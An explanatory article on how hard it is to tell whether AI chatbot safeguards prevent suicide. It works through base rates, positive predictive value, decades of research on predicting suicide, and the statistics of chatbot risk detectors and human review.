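# Evaluating AI safety interventions when the outcome they target is extremely rare

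## What are chatbot safeguards meant to prevent, and how rare is it?

AI chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language, and some users tell them that they want to die. Developers have responded with safeguards, meaning anything they add to a chatbot to prevent harm to or by its users, such as a helpline number on the screen or training that makes the chatbot refuse dangerous requests. It is hard to find out whether safeguards prevent suicides, mostly because suicide is rare. In an average week, about one person in 580,000 worldwide dies by suicide, so nearly every user will survive the week whatever the chatbot does. Suicide researchers have had the same problem with questionnaires and clinical interviews since the 1950s.

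### What developers have added

*AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer by Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, sorts the interventions available to a developer into those in the model itself, in the product built around it, and in company policy.

Work on the model changes what the chatbot says. Anthropic gives its chatbot, Claude, a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that Claude receives before every conversation. It also uses reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards the model for replies Anthropic considers appropriate. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes similar training, which teaches ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm and to steer the user towards help.

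Alongside Claude, Anthropic runs a risk detector, a small, separate AI model that scans conversations for signs of danger and triggers a banner listing helplines. The helplines come from ThroughLine, an organisation that keeps a directory for more than 170 countries. Anthropic intends the detector to trigger broadly, including when a user is worried about somebody else or is writing fiction with suicide as a major theme. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the company would rather offer support that nobody needs than miss a person who could use it. If the user dismisses the banner, it does not reappear for about two hours.

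Some safeguards bring in another person. OpenAI alerts parents when a teenager's linked account shows signs of acute distress, and since May 2026 it has offered adults an optional version, Trusted Contact. The user nominates an adult, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that looks serious, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start that conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that it looks serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The safeguard therefore depends on a company policy about when a private conversation justifies a message to a third party, as well as on software.

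### From distress to outcome

All of these safeguards act somewhere along a chain of events. A person in distress has to mention or hint at it to the chatbot, the model or the risk detector has to recognise this, and the chatbot has to respond well. The user may then call a helpline, tell a friend, close the window or keep typing. The outcome everybody cares about is whether the person is alive days or years later. A developer can see the early steps in its own records, but not this outcome, which happens outside the chatbot.

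Safeguards can fail at any step. According to *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026), roughly 50 to 60% of affected people do not disclose suicidal thoughts or behaviour to others, and it is unclear whether they are more open with a chatbot. Research reported in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently poor at referring users to resources. Safeguards can also go unused. *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) raises the concern that setting up ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature may be a challenge for someone already in crisis.

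We know least about what users do after a chatbot responds. Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, writes in *Chatbot Safety* that showing a helpline link has become the gold standard for a safe response, although there is little evidence that it works. He knew of only one study of uptake, in which about a third of users said they would follow through. Nobody verified how many called, and Insel thinks the true number is probably far lower.

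An example with invented numbers shows how many people can drop out at each step of a chain like this. Suppose 1,000 users would otherwise die by suicide, half of them mention it to the chatbot, and the detector catches 90% of those. A third of the people who see the banner intend to call, half of those do call, and the call saves one caller in ten. That makes 450 detections, 150 intentions, 75 calls and seven or eight lives saved. If the detector caught 99% instead, the developer could truthfully announce that it had cut missed cases by nine-tenths, but the number of lives saved would rise by less than one.

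The calculation leaves out any benefit or harm from the chatbot's own replies. A link to a helpline can also do harm. Saltz and Leibowicz heard that some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric ward against their will. They also argue that a chatbot that ends the conversation during a crisis may be abandoning the user, which may itself count as harm.

A safeguard can also work as intended for someone who would not have died by suicide without it. This is by far the most common case, given the figures for each stage of suicidal behaviour.

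### How rare suicide is

The base rate of an outcome is how often it occurs in a stated population over a stated period. The number can't be interpreted without both. Epidemiologists distinguish incidence, the number of new cases during a period, from prevalence, the share of people who have a condition at a given time or at any time within a period. Deaths can only be measured by incidence, but suicidal thoughts can last, fade and come back, so surveys usually measure their prevalence.

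Suicidal thoughts are far more common than suicide deaths. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates in *Suicide Data and Statistics* that 14.3 million US adults seriously thought about suicide in 2024, 4.6 million planned an attempt and 2.2 million made one. There were 48,824 suicide deaths at all ages that year, or one for about every 290 adults who had serious thoughts of suicide and every 45 who made an attempt. So a user who talks about suicide, sees a banner and is alive a year later would very probably have survived without the banner.

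Those deaths amount to 14.4 per 100,000 people, according to CDC's *Suicide and Self-Harm Injury*. *Suicide Deaths*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, gives a rate of 13.7 because it adjusts to a fixed mix of ages, so that an ageing population does not distort comparisons between years. Provisional data in KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) put the 2025 total nearly 250 higher, a rise of about half a per cent.

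WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* gives the latest estimate of suicide deaths worldwide as 727,000 in 2021. The International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives the age-standardised rate as 8.9 per 100,000, compared with 9.0 in 2019. These figures are uncertain because only 86 of the 183 countries that WHO covers have death records good enough to use directly. WHO relies on statistical models for the other 97, which account for about 61% of the world's suicides. Officials also record some suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined intent, and WHO thinks such errors are probably a bigger problem for suicide than for most causes of death.

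### How a good test can be wrong nearly every time

Rarity also limits what detection can achieve, and the arithmetic is the same for any rare condition. For example, an imaginary disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a million people take a blood test for it. The test has a sensitivity of 99%, meaning it flags 99% of true cases, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it correctly leaves 99% of non-cases unflagged. Most real tests are less accurate than this.

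| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

A patient who tests positive wants to know a third number, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who are true cases. Here it is 99 out of 10,098, or just under 1%. It is this low because there are 9,999 healthy people for every sick one, so even a test that rarely flags a healthy person produces far more false positives than true ones.

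The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of the disease once the result is known:

P(disease | flagged) = P(flagged | disease) × P(disease) / P(flagged)

Write p for the base rate, sens for sensitivity and spec for specificity. The top of the fraction is then sens × p. The bottom is the chance that the test flags anybody at all, which can happen in two ways. Either the person is sick and the test catches it, with probability sens × p, or the person is healthy and the test errs, with probability (1 − spec) × (1 − p). Hence:

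PPV = sens × p / (sens × p + (1 − spec) × (1 − p))

For the imaginary disease, the positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.009999), or 0.98%. Perfect sensitivity would raise it only to 0.99%. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% would bring it to about 9%, because nearly all positive results are false alarms among healthy people.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a test result independently of the base rate, as how many times more common the result is among cases than among non-cases. For a positive result, it is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it, so the odds rise from 1 to 9,999 to 99 to 9,999, or about 1 to 101. The positive result is strong evidence, but the patient is still probably healthy. Even odds would require a likelihood ratio of 9,999.

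Teismann and colleagues quote a calculation by Bryan that applies the same arithmetic to suicide. A screening scale with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a PPV of 96% in a group where 20,000 of every 100,000 people die by suicide. In the whole US population, with 13 suicide deaths per 100,000 people, the same scale would have a PPV of 1.3%.

The base rate depends on the length of the prediction period as well as the population. Teismann and colleagues modelled a much weaker test on patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital, a group at unusually high risk. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the test gave about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction over a year and about 660 over one week. The ratio rises because an alarm for someone who dies three months later counts as correct over a year but false over a week. This is a problem for chatbot safeguards that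 respond during a conversation, because they are concerned with the next hours or days, when the base rate is lowest.

### Fourteen hundred deaths a week

Rare events still add up when the population is big enough. Insel gives ChatGPT roughly 800 million weekly users. Suppose that they die by suicide at the world rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, and that the chatbot has no effect on them whatever. Then:

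800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 deaths a year, or about 1,400 a week

This calculation is illustrative and does not count actual deaths among users. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that users resemble the world population. At the US rate of 14.4, it would be about 2,200. In the United States, men die by suicide at nearly four times the rate of women, and people aged 80 and over have the highest rates, so the mix of sexes and ages among users could raise or lower the figure substantially.

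Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a very similar number in an interview with Tucker Carlson on September 10, 2025 (transcribed by The Singju Post). He said that 15,000 people a week die by suicide and that about 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT, so 1,500 people a week talk to it and still kill themselves, "assuming this is right". Fortune (2025) compared his weekly total with WHO's figure of about 720,000 suicides a year, which is closer to 14,000 a week. Using that figure, Altman's estimate would be 1,400 a week.

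Both calculations multiply the world's suicides by ChatGPT's share of the world's population (800 million people, or about a tenth), so they were almost bound to match, and the match doesn't confirm either one. Altman went on to say of those who died, "They probably talked about it. We probably didn't save their lives." Neither statement follows from the calculation, because a person can use ChatGPT for homework all week and never mention despair.

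Neither figure measures harm or benefit. The 1,400 weekly deaths are what we would expect if the chatbot had no effect, but the total would be the same if it prevented 200 deaths a week and caused 200 others. If a count found 1,250 deaths instead, the chatbot might be saving lives, or its users might be at lower risk than average. To tell which, we would need to know how many of the same users would have died without it, and we can't learn that by multiplying population figures. The question is still worth studying because of its scale. A safeguard that prevented one in ten of the hypothetical 1,400 deaths would save about 7,000 people a year, though the developer would see almost no sign of it on any given day.

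### Causing, preventing and predicting

People who argue over numbers like these often confuse three questions that require different comparisons: whether chatbots cause deaths, whether a safeguard prevents them, and who will die.

Whether chatbots cause deaths depends on what would have happened to the same people without them. Insel writes that nobody should be surprised that some users die by suicide, since people in therapy do too, and that the real question is whether chatbots make things better or worse. Lawsuits such as the one brought by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who claim that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself, concern the cause of one death. Even if every allegation in such a case is true, chatbots could still have either raised or lowered the total number of suicides among their hundreds of millions of users.

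Whether a safeguard prevents deaths depends on what would have happened to the same users of the same chatbot without it. The safeguard's effect can differ from the effect of the chatbot as a whole. A banner could save lives even on a chatbot that never made anybody worse, because users bring troubles that began elsewhere. It could also fail to save any of the users whom a chatbot did push towards suicide.

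Testing a prediction of who will die requires only the forecast and a record of who died. But even a perfect forecast saves nobody without an effective response, and some safeguards need no forecast. ChatGPT's refusal to give instructions for suicide, for example, applies to everyone who asks. Anthropic's banners and OpenAI's alerts do depend on identifying particular people. An unneeded banner takes a second to dismiss, but an unneeded alert tells a friend or relative something private and possibly wrong. OpenAI therefore needs more confidence to send an alert than Anthropic needs to show a banner, which is one reason for OpenAI to have human reviewers check cases first.

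## How well can suicide be predicted?

Psychologists recognised the problem of false alarms about suicide seventy years ago. *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (Rosen, 1954) used suicide as an example of the limits on predicting any infrequent event. A year later, *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) set the standard that an efficient psychological test must allow more correct decisions than the base rate alone. This standard is very hard to meet for suicide, because a psychologist can be right about nearly every patient by predicting that none will die by suicide.

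*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that Meehl and Rosen also noticed their colleagues often confused a sign's sensitivity with its positive predictive value (PPV). For example, even if 90% of people who die by suicide had felt hopeless, it wouldn't follow that 90% of hopeless people will die by suicide.

### Pokorny's veterans

Alex Pokorny, a psychiatrist in Houston, tried to predict suicides among 4,800 men admitted one after another to the psychiatric wards of a veterans' hospital. In this prospective study, *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983), Pokorny's team first rated the men on most of the measures that earlier studies had linked to suicide, then waited to see what happened to them.

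*Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) reports that Pokorny classed 803 men as high risk and the other 3,997 as lower risk. Within five years, 30 of the high-risk men (3.7%) and 37 of the others (0.9%) died by suicide. The rate was four times higher in the high-risk group, but 96.3% of the men in it did not die by suicide, and more than half of the suicides were in the lower-risk group.

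The assessments failed Meehl and Rosen's standard because they were right about 3,990 men (83%), while predicting that nobody would die by suicide would have been right about 4,733 (98.6%). That comparison counts a missed death and a false alarm as equally bad, but Pokorny did not consider them equally bad. He wrote that he could accept a test that missed half the suicides if it gave no false positives, but could not accept labelling up to a quarter of patients as future suicides when only 1 to 5% were. He also tried single questionnaire items, scores that combined related items, and formulas that weighted the items to best separate the two groups. Each attempt missed many cases and raised too many false alarms to be workable.

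A later study of 1,906 patients with mood disorders was even less successful at predicting suicide. Nielssen and colleagues report that none of the 46 patients who died by suicide were in its high-risk group, which was smaller than Pokorny's.

### Fifty years of risk factors

Researchers have since found many risk factors. The largest summary, a 2017 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Franklin and colleagues, covered 365 studies that followed people over time. According to Teismann and colleagues, it found that any single risk factor predicted suicide attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance, and that prediction had not improved in fifty years.

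A strong risk factor can still predict badly. Teismann and colleagues cite a study that followed more than 80,000 people for four years after they filled in a depression questionnaire. People who thought about death or self-harm almost every day were ten times as likely to die by suicide as people who never did. But only 1 in 3,000 of the people without such thoughts died by suicide during the study, so the rate for those with near-daily thoughts was 10 in 3,000, and 99.7% of them did not die by suicide in that time.

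Combining risk factors has not helped much, though no therapist would judge a patient on one factor, as Franklin's result does. Large and colleagues pooled 37 studies of psychiatric patients that used at least two factors to pick out a high-risk group. Over an average of about five years, 5.5% of high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others, and 44% of the deaths were among the others. These results are close to what Pokorny found in Houston. Clinicians' own judgement did no better in a meta-analysis by Woodford and colleagues of self-injury after hospital treatment. Of the patients who went on to injure themselves, clinicians had rated 70% as not at risk, and about 80% of the patients they rated as high risk did not injure themselves.

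*Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2017) pooled the positive predictive values (PPVs) of the questionnaires and scales that hospitals use. The pooled PPV was 5.5% for suicide and 26.3% for self-harm, which is much more common. In the high-quality studies of self-harm, it was 16.1%. Carter and colleagues concluded that no high-risk label was clinically useful and that the base rate limits how high the PPV can be.

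### Machine learning

Machine learning seemed likely to improve on these results, because software can search millions of health records for combinations of factors that no clinician would think of. One early project used the US Army's detailed personnel data to predict suicides among 53,769 soldiers in the year after they left a psychiatric hospital. According to Nielssen and colleagues, the 5% of admissions with the highest predicted risk had 22 times the suicide risk of the rest and accounted for just over half of the suicides. But only 1.3% of the high-risk group died by suicide.

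Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, found the same pattern in 64 models from 17 studies, with more than 14 million participants. Overall accuracy was good, at 0.80 or higher in most models, but most had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 1% or less for suicide deaths.

Both results can be true because measures of overall accuracy leave out the base rate. The usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who died by suicide than to a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The AUC compares one case with one non-case, but a hospital using the model has to find one case among hundreds or thousands of non-cases.

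*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies containing 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. It separated cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients, from case-control studies, which pick people who had the outcome and compare them with others who did not.

| Outcome and study design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | PPV |
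|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 9% |

The algorithms were no better than the old questionnaires. More complex modelling may not help either, at least with health records. Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023) found in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* that it did not improve prediction.

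Spittal and colleagues then calculated the PPV an algorithm would have over one year in different populations. The best likelihood ratio they found was about 10, and a ratio of 50 is much higher than that.

| Outcome and population | Base rate | PPV at a likelihood ratio of 10 | PPV at a likelihood ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide, after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20% |
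| Suicide, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 51% |
| Self-harm, after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% | 78% |
| Self-harm, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 91% |

As with the blood test, the likelihood ratio multiplies the odds. In the third row, odds of 2 to 98 become 20 to 98, or 17%, while in the general population 1 to 9,999 becomes 10 to 9,999, or 0.1%. The 66% at the bottom of the table is for repeated self-harm. For suicide deaths, the highest figure at a likelihood ratio of 10 is 17%.

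These numbers are still optimistic for decisions a hospital has to make quickly. The 6.5% base rate for self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital covers a whole year. Over the first four weeks the rate is 2.1%, so even a likelihood ratio of 20 gives a PPV of only 30%.

### How a 6% PPV can become 90%

Some published models have much higher PPVs than these, often because of how the researchers chose their sample. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%, as in the first row of Spittal's results. Researchers try it on the records of 1,000 people who died by suicide and 1,000 who did not. It flags 450 of the first group and 50 of the second, so 450 of the 500 people flagged died by suicide, a PPV of 90%.

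Now suppose a health service uses the test on 100,000 patients, 0.7% of whom will die by suicide. The test flags 315 of the 700 who will die and 4,965 of the 99,300 who won't, so the PPV is 6%. The test's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. The PPV was 90% before because the researchers chose a sample in which half the people were cases.

One study in Spittal's review compared Turkish patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people. The patients made up 45% of the 218 participants, and the PPV was 83.5%. At the 2.1% base rate that Spittal and colleagues use for self-harm, the same likelihood ratio would give a PPV of about 12%.

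Spittal and colleagues corrected for this by applying the base rate from cohort studies to both designs, which is why the two PPVs for self-harm in their results are so similar. The correction does not remove the difference in AUC, which does not depend on the share of cases. For self-harm, the AUC was 0.93 in case-control studies and 0.80 in cohort studies, probably because suicidal patients are easier to tell from healthy people than from other patients. *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model* shows a similar effect within one hospital system, where a model's AUC was 0.84 across all patients but 0.63 among psychiatric inpatients. The review's headline range for sensitivity, 45 to 82%, therefore needs careful reading, because the 82% comes only from case-control studies. In the cohort studies, sensitivity was below 50%.

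Researchers can also create this problem after collecting their data, by rebalancing it to make the outcome less rare. This can help software learn from few cases, but it makes the predicted risks too high unless someone adjusts them to the true base rate. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 167 models and found that the developers of 41 had rebalanced their data. Only one of those 41 models had the adjustment.

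### Two problems with rare outcomes

Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) point out in *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* that rarity causes two problems, and that larger datasets solve only one of them.

Enough data can solve the problem of finding the risk factors. Suppose that 1% of people without a risk factor have the outcome, and that the factor doubles the risk. If half the population has the factor, researchers need more than 5,000 people for a 90% chance of detecting the effect. If only a tenth has it, they need more than 14,000. Models that use many factors require even more people. A common rule of thumb is at least ten cases for each factor, but Fanshawe and Fazel cite one study that examined 2,978 factors with 222 cases and another that examined 272 factors with 33 suicides. With so few cases per factor, software easily picks up coincidences in the dataset.

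The other problem is that the factors, once found, are too weak. Fanshawe and Fazel give a formula for how strong they would have to be. Let p be the base rate, S the sensitivity, and RR the relative risk, meaning how many times likelier the outcome is among flagged people than among unflagged people. Then:

RR = (PPV − S × p) / (p × (1 − S))

With a base rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 50%, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 10% requires a relative risk of 19, and a PPV of 50% requires 99. The relative risk was 4 in Pokorny's high-risk group and 22 in the Army's. A million more records would make these estimates more precise but wouldn't raise the relative risks themselves.

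Fanshawe and Fazel advise against using a prediction on its own to decide who gets help, but they think one can help a clinician who also knows the patient. For example, learning that the patient's risk is 5 or 10% instead of 1% can prompt the clinician and patient to write a safety plan together.

### When a low PPV is good enough

The best case for prediction comes from studies like *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon et al., 2018), which used records of nearly 20 million visits by 3 million patients in seven US health systems. The study built its models on 65% of the visits and tested them on the other 35%. Among visits to mental health specialists, the 5% with the highest risk scores were followed by 48% of the suicide deaths and 43% of the suicide attempts within 90 days. The models did better than a questionnaire, on which the 6% of patients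 who reported frequent thoughts of death or self-harm accounted for about a third of attempts and deaths.

The PPV was still only 0.26% for deaths, or one death for about every 385 flagged visits. For attempts it was 5.4%. Simon and colleagues argue that 5.4% is as good as or better than the figures for widely accepted tools that predict strokes and heart disease, which often count events over many years instead of 90 days. A stricter cut-off that flagged only the top 1% of visits would have raised the PPV for deaths only to 0.62%, and the model would have caught 23% of deaths instead of 48%.

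Whether 0.26% is too low depends on what happens to the people the model flags. Kessler, Bossarte and colleagues argue in *Suicide prediction models* (2019) that researchers should judge these tools by their net benefit for a specific clinical decision. Net benefit is the number of true cases found minus the number of false alarms, where each false alarm counts as a fraction of a case based on how much harm it does.

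For example, 10,000 visits flagged by Simon's model would include 26 followed by a suicide and 9,974 false alarms. Suppose a clinic would make 1,000 unnecessary phone calls to reach one person who would otherwise die. The false alarms then offset about 10 of the 26 cases, leaving a net benefit of 26 − 10 = 16. Now suppose the clinic responds with a hospital stay instead, and would accept only 100 unnecessary stays per such person. The false alarms then outweigh the 26 cases, and the net benefit is 26 − 100 = −74. The clinic should therefore use the model to decide whom to call, but not whom to admit. These exchange rates are invented, and choosing real ones is a judgement about values as well as facts.

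Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy requirements for cost-effective suicide risk prediction among primary care patients*, estimated how accurate a model would have to be for two kinds of help to be cost-effective, which they defined as costing no more than $150,000 for each additional year of life in good health.

| | Follow-up contact | Cognitive behavioural therapy |
|---|---|---|
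| Yearly cost per person | $96 | $1,088 |
| Assumed reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| PPV needed for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed for deaths | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| Sensitivity needed, if specificity is 95% | 17% | 36% |

Ross and colleagues concluded that several existing models were accurate enough to try out. Simon's model for specialist visits clears all of these thresholds, although the comparison is rough because Ross and colleagues considered everyone with a primary care doctor.

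A cost-effective programme may still prevent only a small share of suicides. With a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 95%, Ross and colleagues estimated that follow-up contact would reduce suicide deaths from 15.3 to 14.8 per 100,000 people a year, and that therapy would reduce them to 13.7. In a population of a million, follow-up contact would prevent about 5 of 153 deaths a year. The estimates also assume that the interventions work as well in practice as they did in earlier studies. Kessler and colleagues were more cautious. They wrote that existing prediction tools had little clinical value and might sometimes do more harm than good, and that nobody could fairly judge the potential of better tools without more evidence about whether the interventions work.

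Nielssen and colleagues raise a different objection, that an intervention effective and harmless enough to give to hundreds of people who don't need it should not be withheld from patients rated as low risk. Even these patients are much more likely to die by suicide than the general public, and they account for about half of the deaths. Nielssen and colleagues would instead offer good care to every patient. Spittal and colleagues agree, and list treatments that work for people who have harmed themselves and don't require sorting them by risk.

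This objection is convincing when help costs very little, but less so when help is expensive or scarce. At Ross's prices, a year of therapy would cost about $1.1 billion for a million people, or about $54 million for the 5% at highest risk. A health service that can't afford to treat everyone has to choose whom to treat. Without a model, it will probably rely on clinicians' judgement, which also has a poor record.

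### How good is the evidence?

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, advises clinicians not to use risk categories to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment after self-harm. Seyedsalehi and colleagues object that NICE based its advice on a review of only two studies.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that much of the criticism is aimed at the wrong kind of tool. Sensitivity and PPV apply to tools that sort patients into high and low risk, but a model can instead give each patient a probability and leave the decision to the patient and clinician. Calibration then matters most, meaning whether predicted risks match observed rates. For example, about 2% of patients given a 2% risk should have the outcome.

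Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed 167 models and found that developers had assessed calibration for only 15. Only 14 had been tested on new data, and every development study had a high risk of bias. The reviewers nevertheless identified five models that performed well on new data, including some of Simon's and one called OxMIS, which estimates the one-year risk of suicide for people with severe mental illness. But when researchers retested Simon's models for suicide deaths, the models overestimated the risk of the highest-scoring patients by a factor of two to four.

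Neither side is entirely neutral. Fazel, an author of both papers, also led the study that introduced OxMIS, and Spittal's critical review shares four authors with the earlier review by Carter and colleagues. But their numbers don't conflict much. For suicide deaths, Spittal and colleagues found a pooled AUC of 0.69, and Seyedsalehi and colleagues found a median of 0.76 for models tested on new data. They mostly disagree about whether a model this accurate can improve care, which can't be determined from its accuracy.

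### Prediction and prevention

A treatment can prevent suicides even if nobody can predict them, so the failure of Pokorny's forecasts doesn't show whether his hospital could have prevented deaths. If the hospital had had a treatment that prevented a fifth of suicides, giving it to the 803 high-risk men would have saved about 6 lives, and giving it to all 4,800 would have saved about 13.

Good predictions don't show that prevention works either. Simon's AUC of 0.86 for suicide deaths after specialist visits would have been the same even if clinics had no useful help to offer. By 2024, the US Veterans Health Administration had begun to act on risk scores, but Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no prospective study that had measured how any suicide prediction model affected patients.

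Successful prevention can even make a model look worse. Suppose a clinic calls the patients after all 10,000 flagged visits in the earlier example, and the calls prevent 10 of the 26 deaths. The PPV falls from 0.26% to 0.16%, because the 10 people the calls saved now count as false alarms. The clinic's records would look the same if those 10 people had never been in danger. George E. Murphy, a psychiatrist who wrote about suicide prediction in the 1980s, wrote that prevention "generates no data," although he thought treatment for mental illness must already be preventing some suicides.

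## What does an alarm from a chatbot's risk detector mean?

An alarm from a risk detector can mean that a conversation contains signs of suicidal thinking, or that the user is going to attempt suicide. Clinicians can check the first by reading the conversation, but checking the second requires knowing what the user did afterwards, which a developer rarely learns. Even if most flagged conversations do contain signs of suicidal thinking, nearly all the alarms can be wrong as predictions of an attempt, because most people who think about suicide don't attempt it.

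### Two-stage detectors

A detector that scans every conversation has to be fast and cheap to run, which limits how carefully it can judge each one. Developers can get around this by working in two stages. A broad filter first flags any possible sign of danger, then a larger AI model or a person checks only the flagged conversations, more slowly and precisely. For OpenAI's alerts to parents, software flags the exchange and specially trained staff review it, as Jackson reported in *ChatGPT’s New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm* (2025).

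Here is an example with invented numbers. Of a million users in one week, 1,250 show signs of suicidal thinking. The filter has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. The second check confirms 90% of the true cases that reach it and dismisses 98% of the false alarms.

| | Users showing signs | Other users | Share who show signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,250 | 998,750 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the filter | 1,188 | 9,988 | 11% |
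| Confirmed by the second check | 1,069 | 200 | 84% |

The two stages together have a specificity of 99.98%, far better than the filter alone, but sensitivity drops from 95% to about 86%. The second check can only remove people from the list, so it can't recover anyone the filter missed. This is why developers make the filter broad. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a failure of this kind, in which ChatGPT didn't block content it should have blocked, usually because the software rated the content as less severe than it was.

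With 800 million users, the broad filter in this example would send about 9 million cases a week to the second check. At five minutes each, that would keep nearly 19,000 people busy full-time. OpenAI's small team reviews cases only from users who have nominated a trusted contact, which reduces the load. But its filter is probably also much narrower than the one in this example, so it would miss more people.

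The example also assumes that the second check is equally accurate on every kind of conversation. But the conversations the filter misclassifies are often ambiguous, such as a dark joke or a story with a suicidal narrator, and a reviewer may misjudge them too.

### How many users show signs of suicidal thinking?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how often such signs appear. About 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, a broader category than the suicide-related one it used for users.

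ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was 1.2 million people. This led to headlines such as ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. By September 2026, ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users. If the share hadn't changed, the total would now be over 1.5 million, but OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed.

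OpenAI also warned about detection errors. A footnote describes a trade-off between precision (positive predictive value, or PPV) and recall (sensitivity): to catch a useful share of the true cases, OpenAI has to accept some false positives. The post doesn't give the detector's sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't tell how much these errors affect the 0.15%.

The Rogan–Gladen correction, a formula from epidemiology, shows how much it could matter. Let f be the share of users the detector flags and t the share who truly show signs. The detector flags some true cases and some other users, so:

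f = sens × t + (1 − spec) × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (f + spec − 1) / (sens + spec − 1)

Suppose that the 0.15% is the raw share of users flagged, and that sensitivity is 80%. Both are assumptions, since OpenAI may already have corrected its figure. With a specificity of 99.9%, the true share is (0.0015 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0005 / 0.799, or about 0.06%. Small changes in specificity change the answer a great deal:

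| Specificity | True share of users | Number among 800 million | PPV for signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.85% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 99.9% | 0.06% | 500,000 | 33% |
| 99.95% | 0.13% | 1,000,000 | 67% |
| 99.99% | 0.18% | 1,400,000 | 93% |
| 100% | 0.19% | 1,500,000 | 100% |

The same 0.15% could therefore come from half a million users or from one and a half million. At 99.85% specificity, false alarms alone would account for every flag. Specificity can't be lower than that for a detector that flags only 0.15% of users, because the true share would then be negative. Even with specificity this high, most of the detector's alarms could be false.

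Clinicians would have to read a lot of conversations to measure specificity this precisely. Among 10,000 users who showed no signs, a detector with 99.9% specificity would flag about 10 and one with 99.95% would flag about 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sensitivity is even harder to measure, because the missed cases are among all the users the detector didn't flag. In the 99.95% row of the table, only about 1 in 4,000 unflagged users is a missed case.

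A detector's specificity also depends on whether the developer measures it per message or per user. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and its errors are independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages a week has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm that week. The specificity is 99.999% per message but 99.9% per user over a week, and the people who use the chatbot most are most likely to get false alarms.

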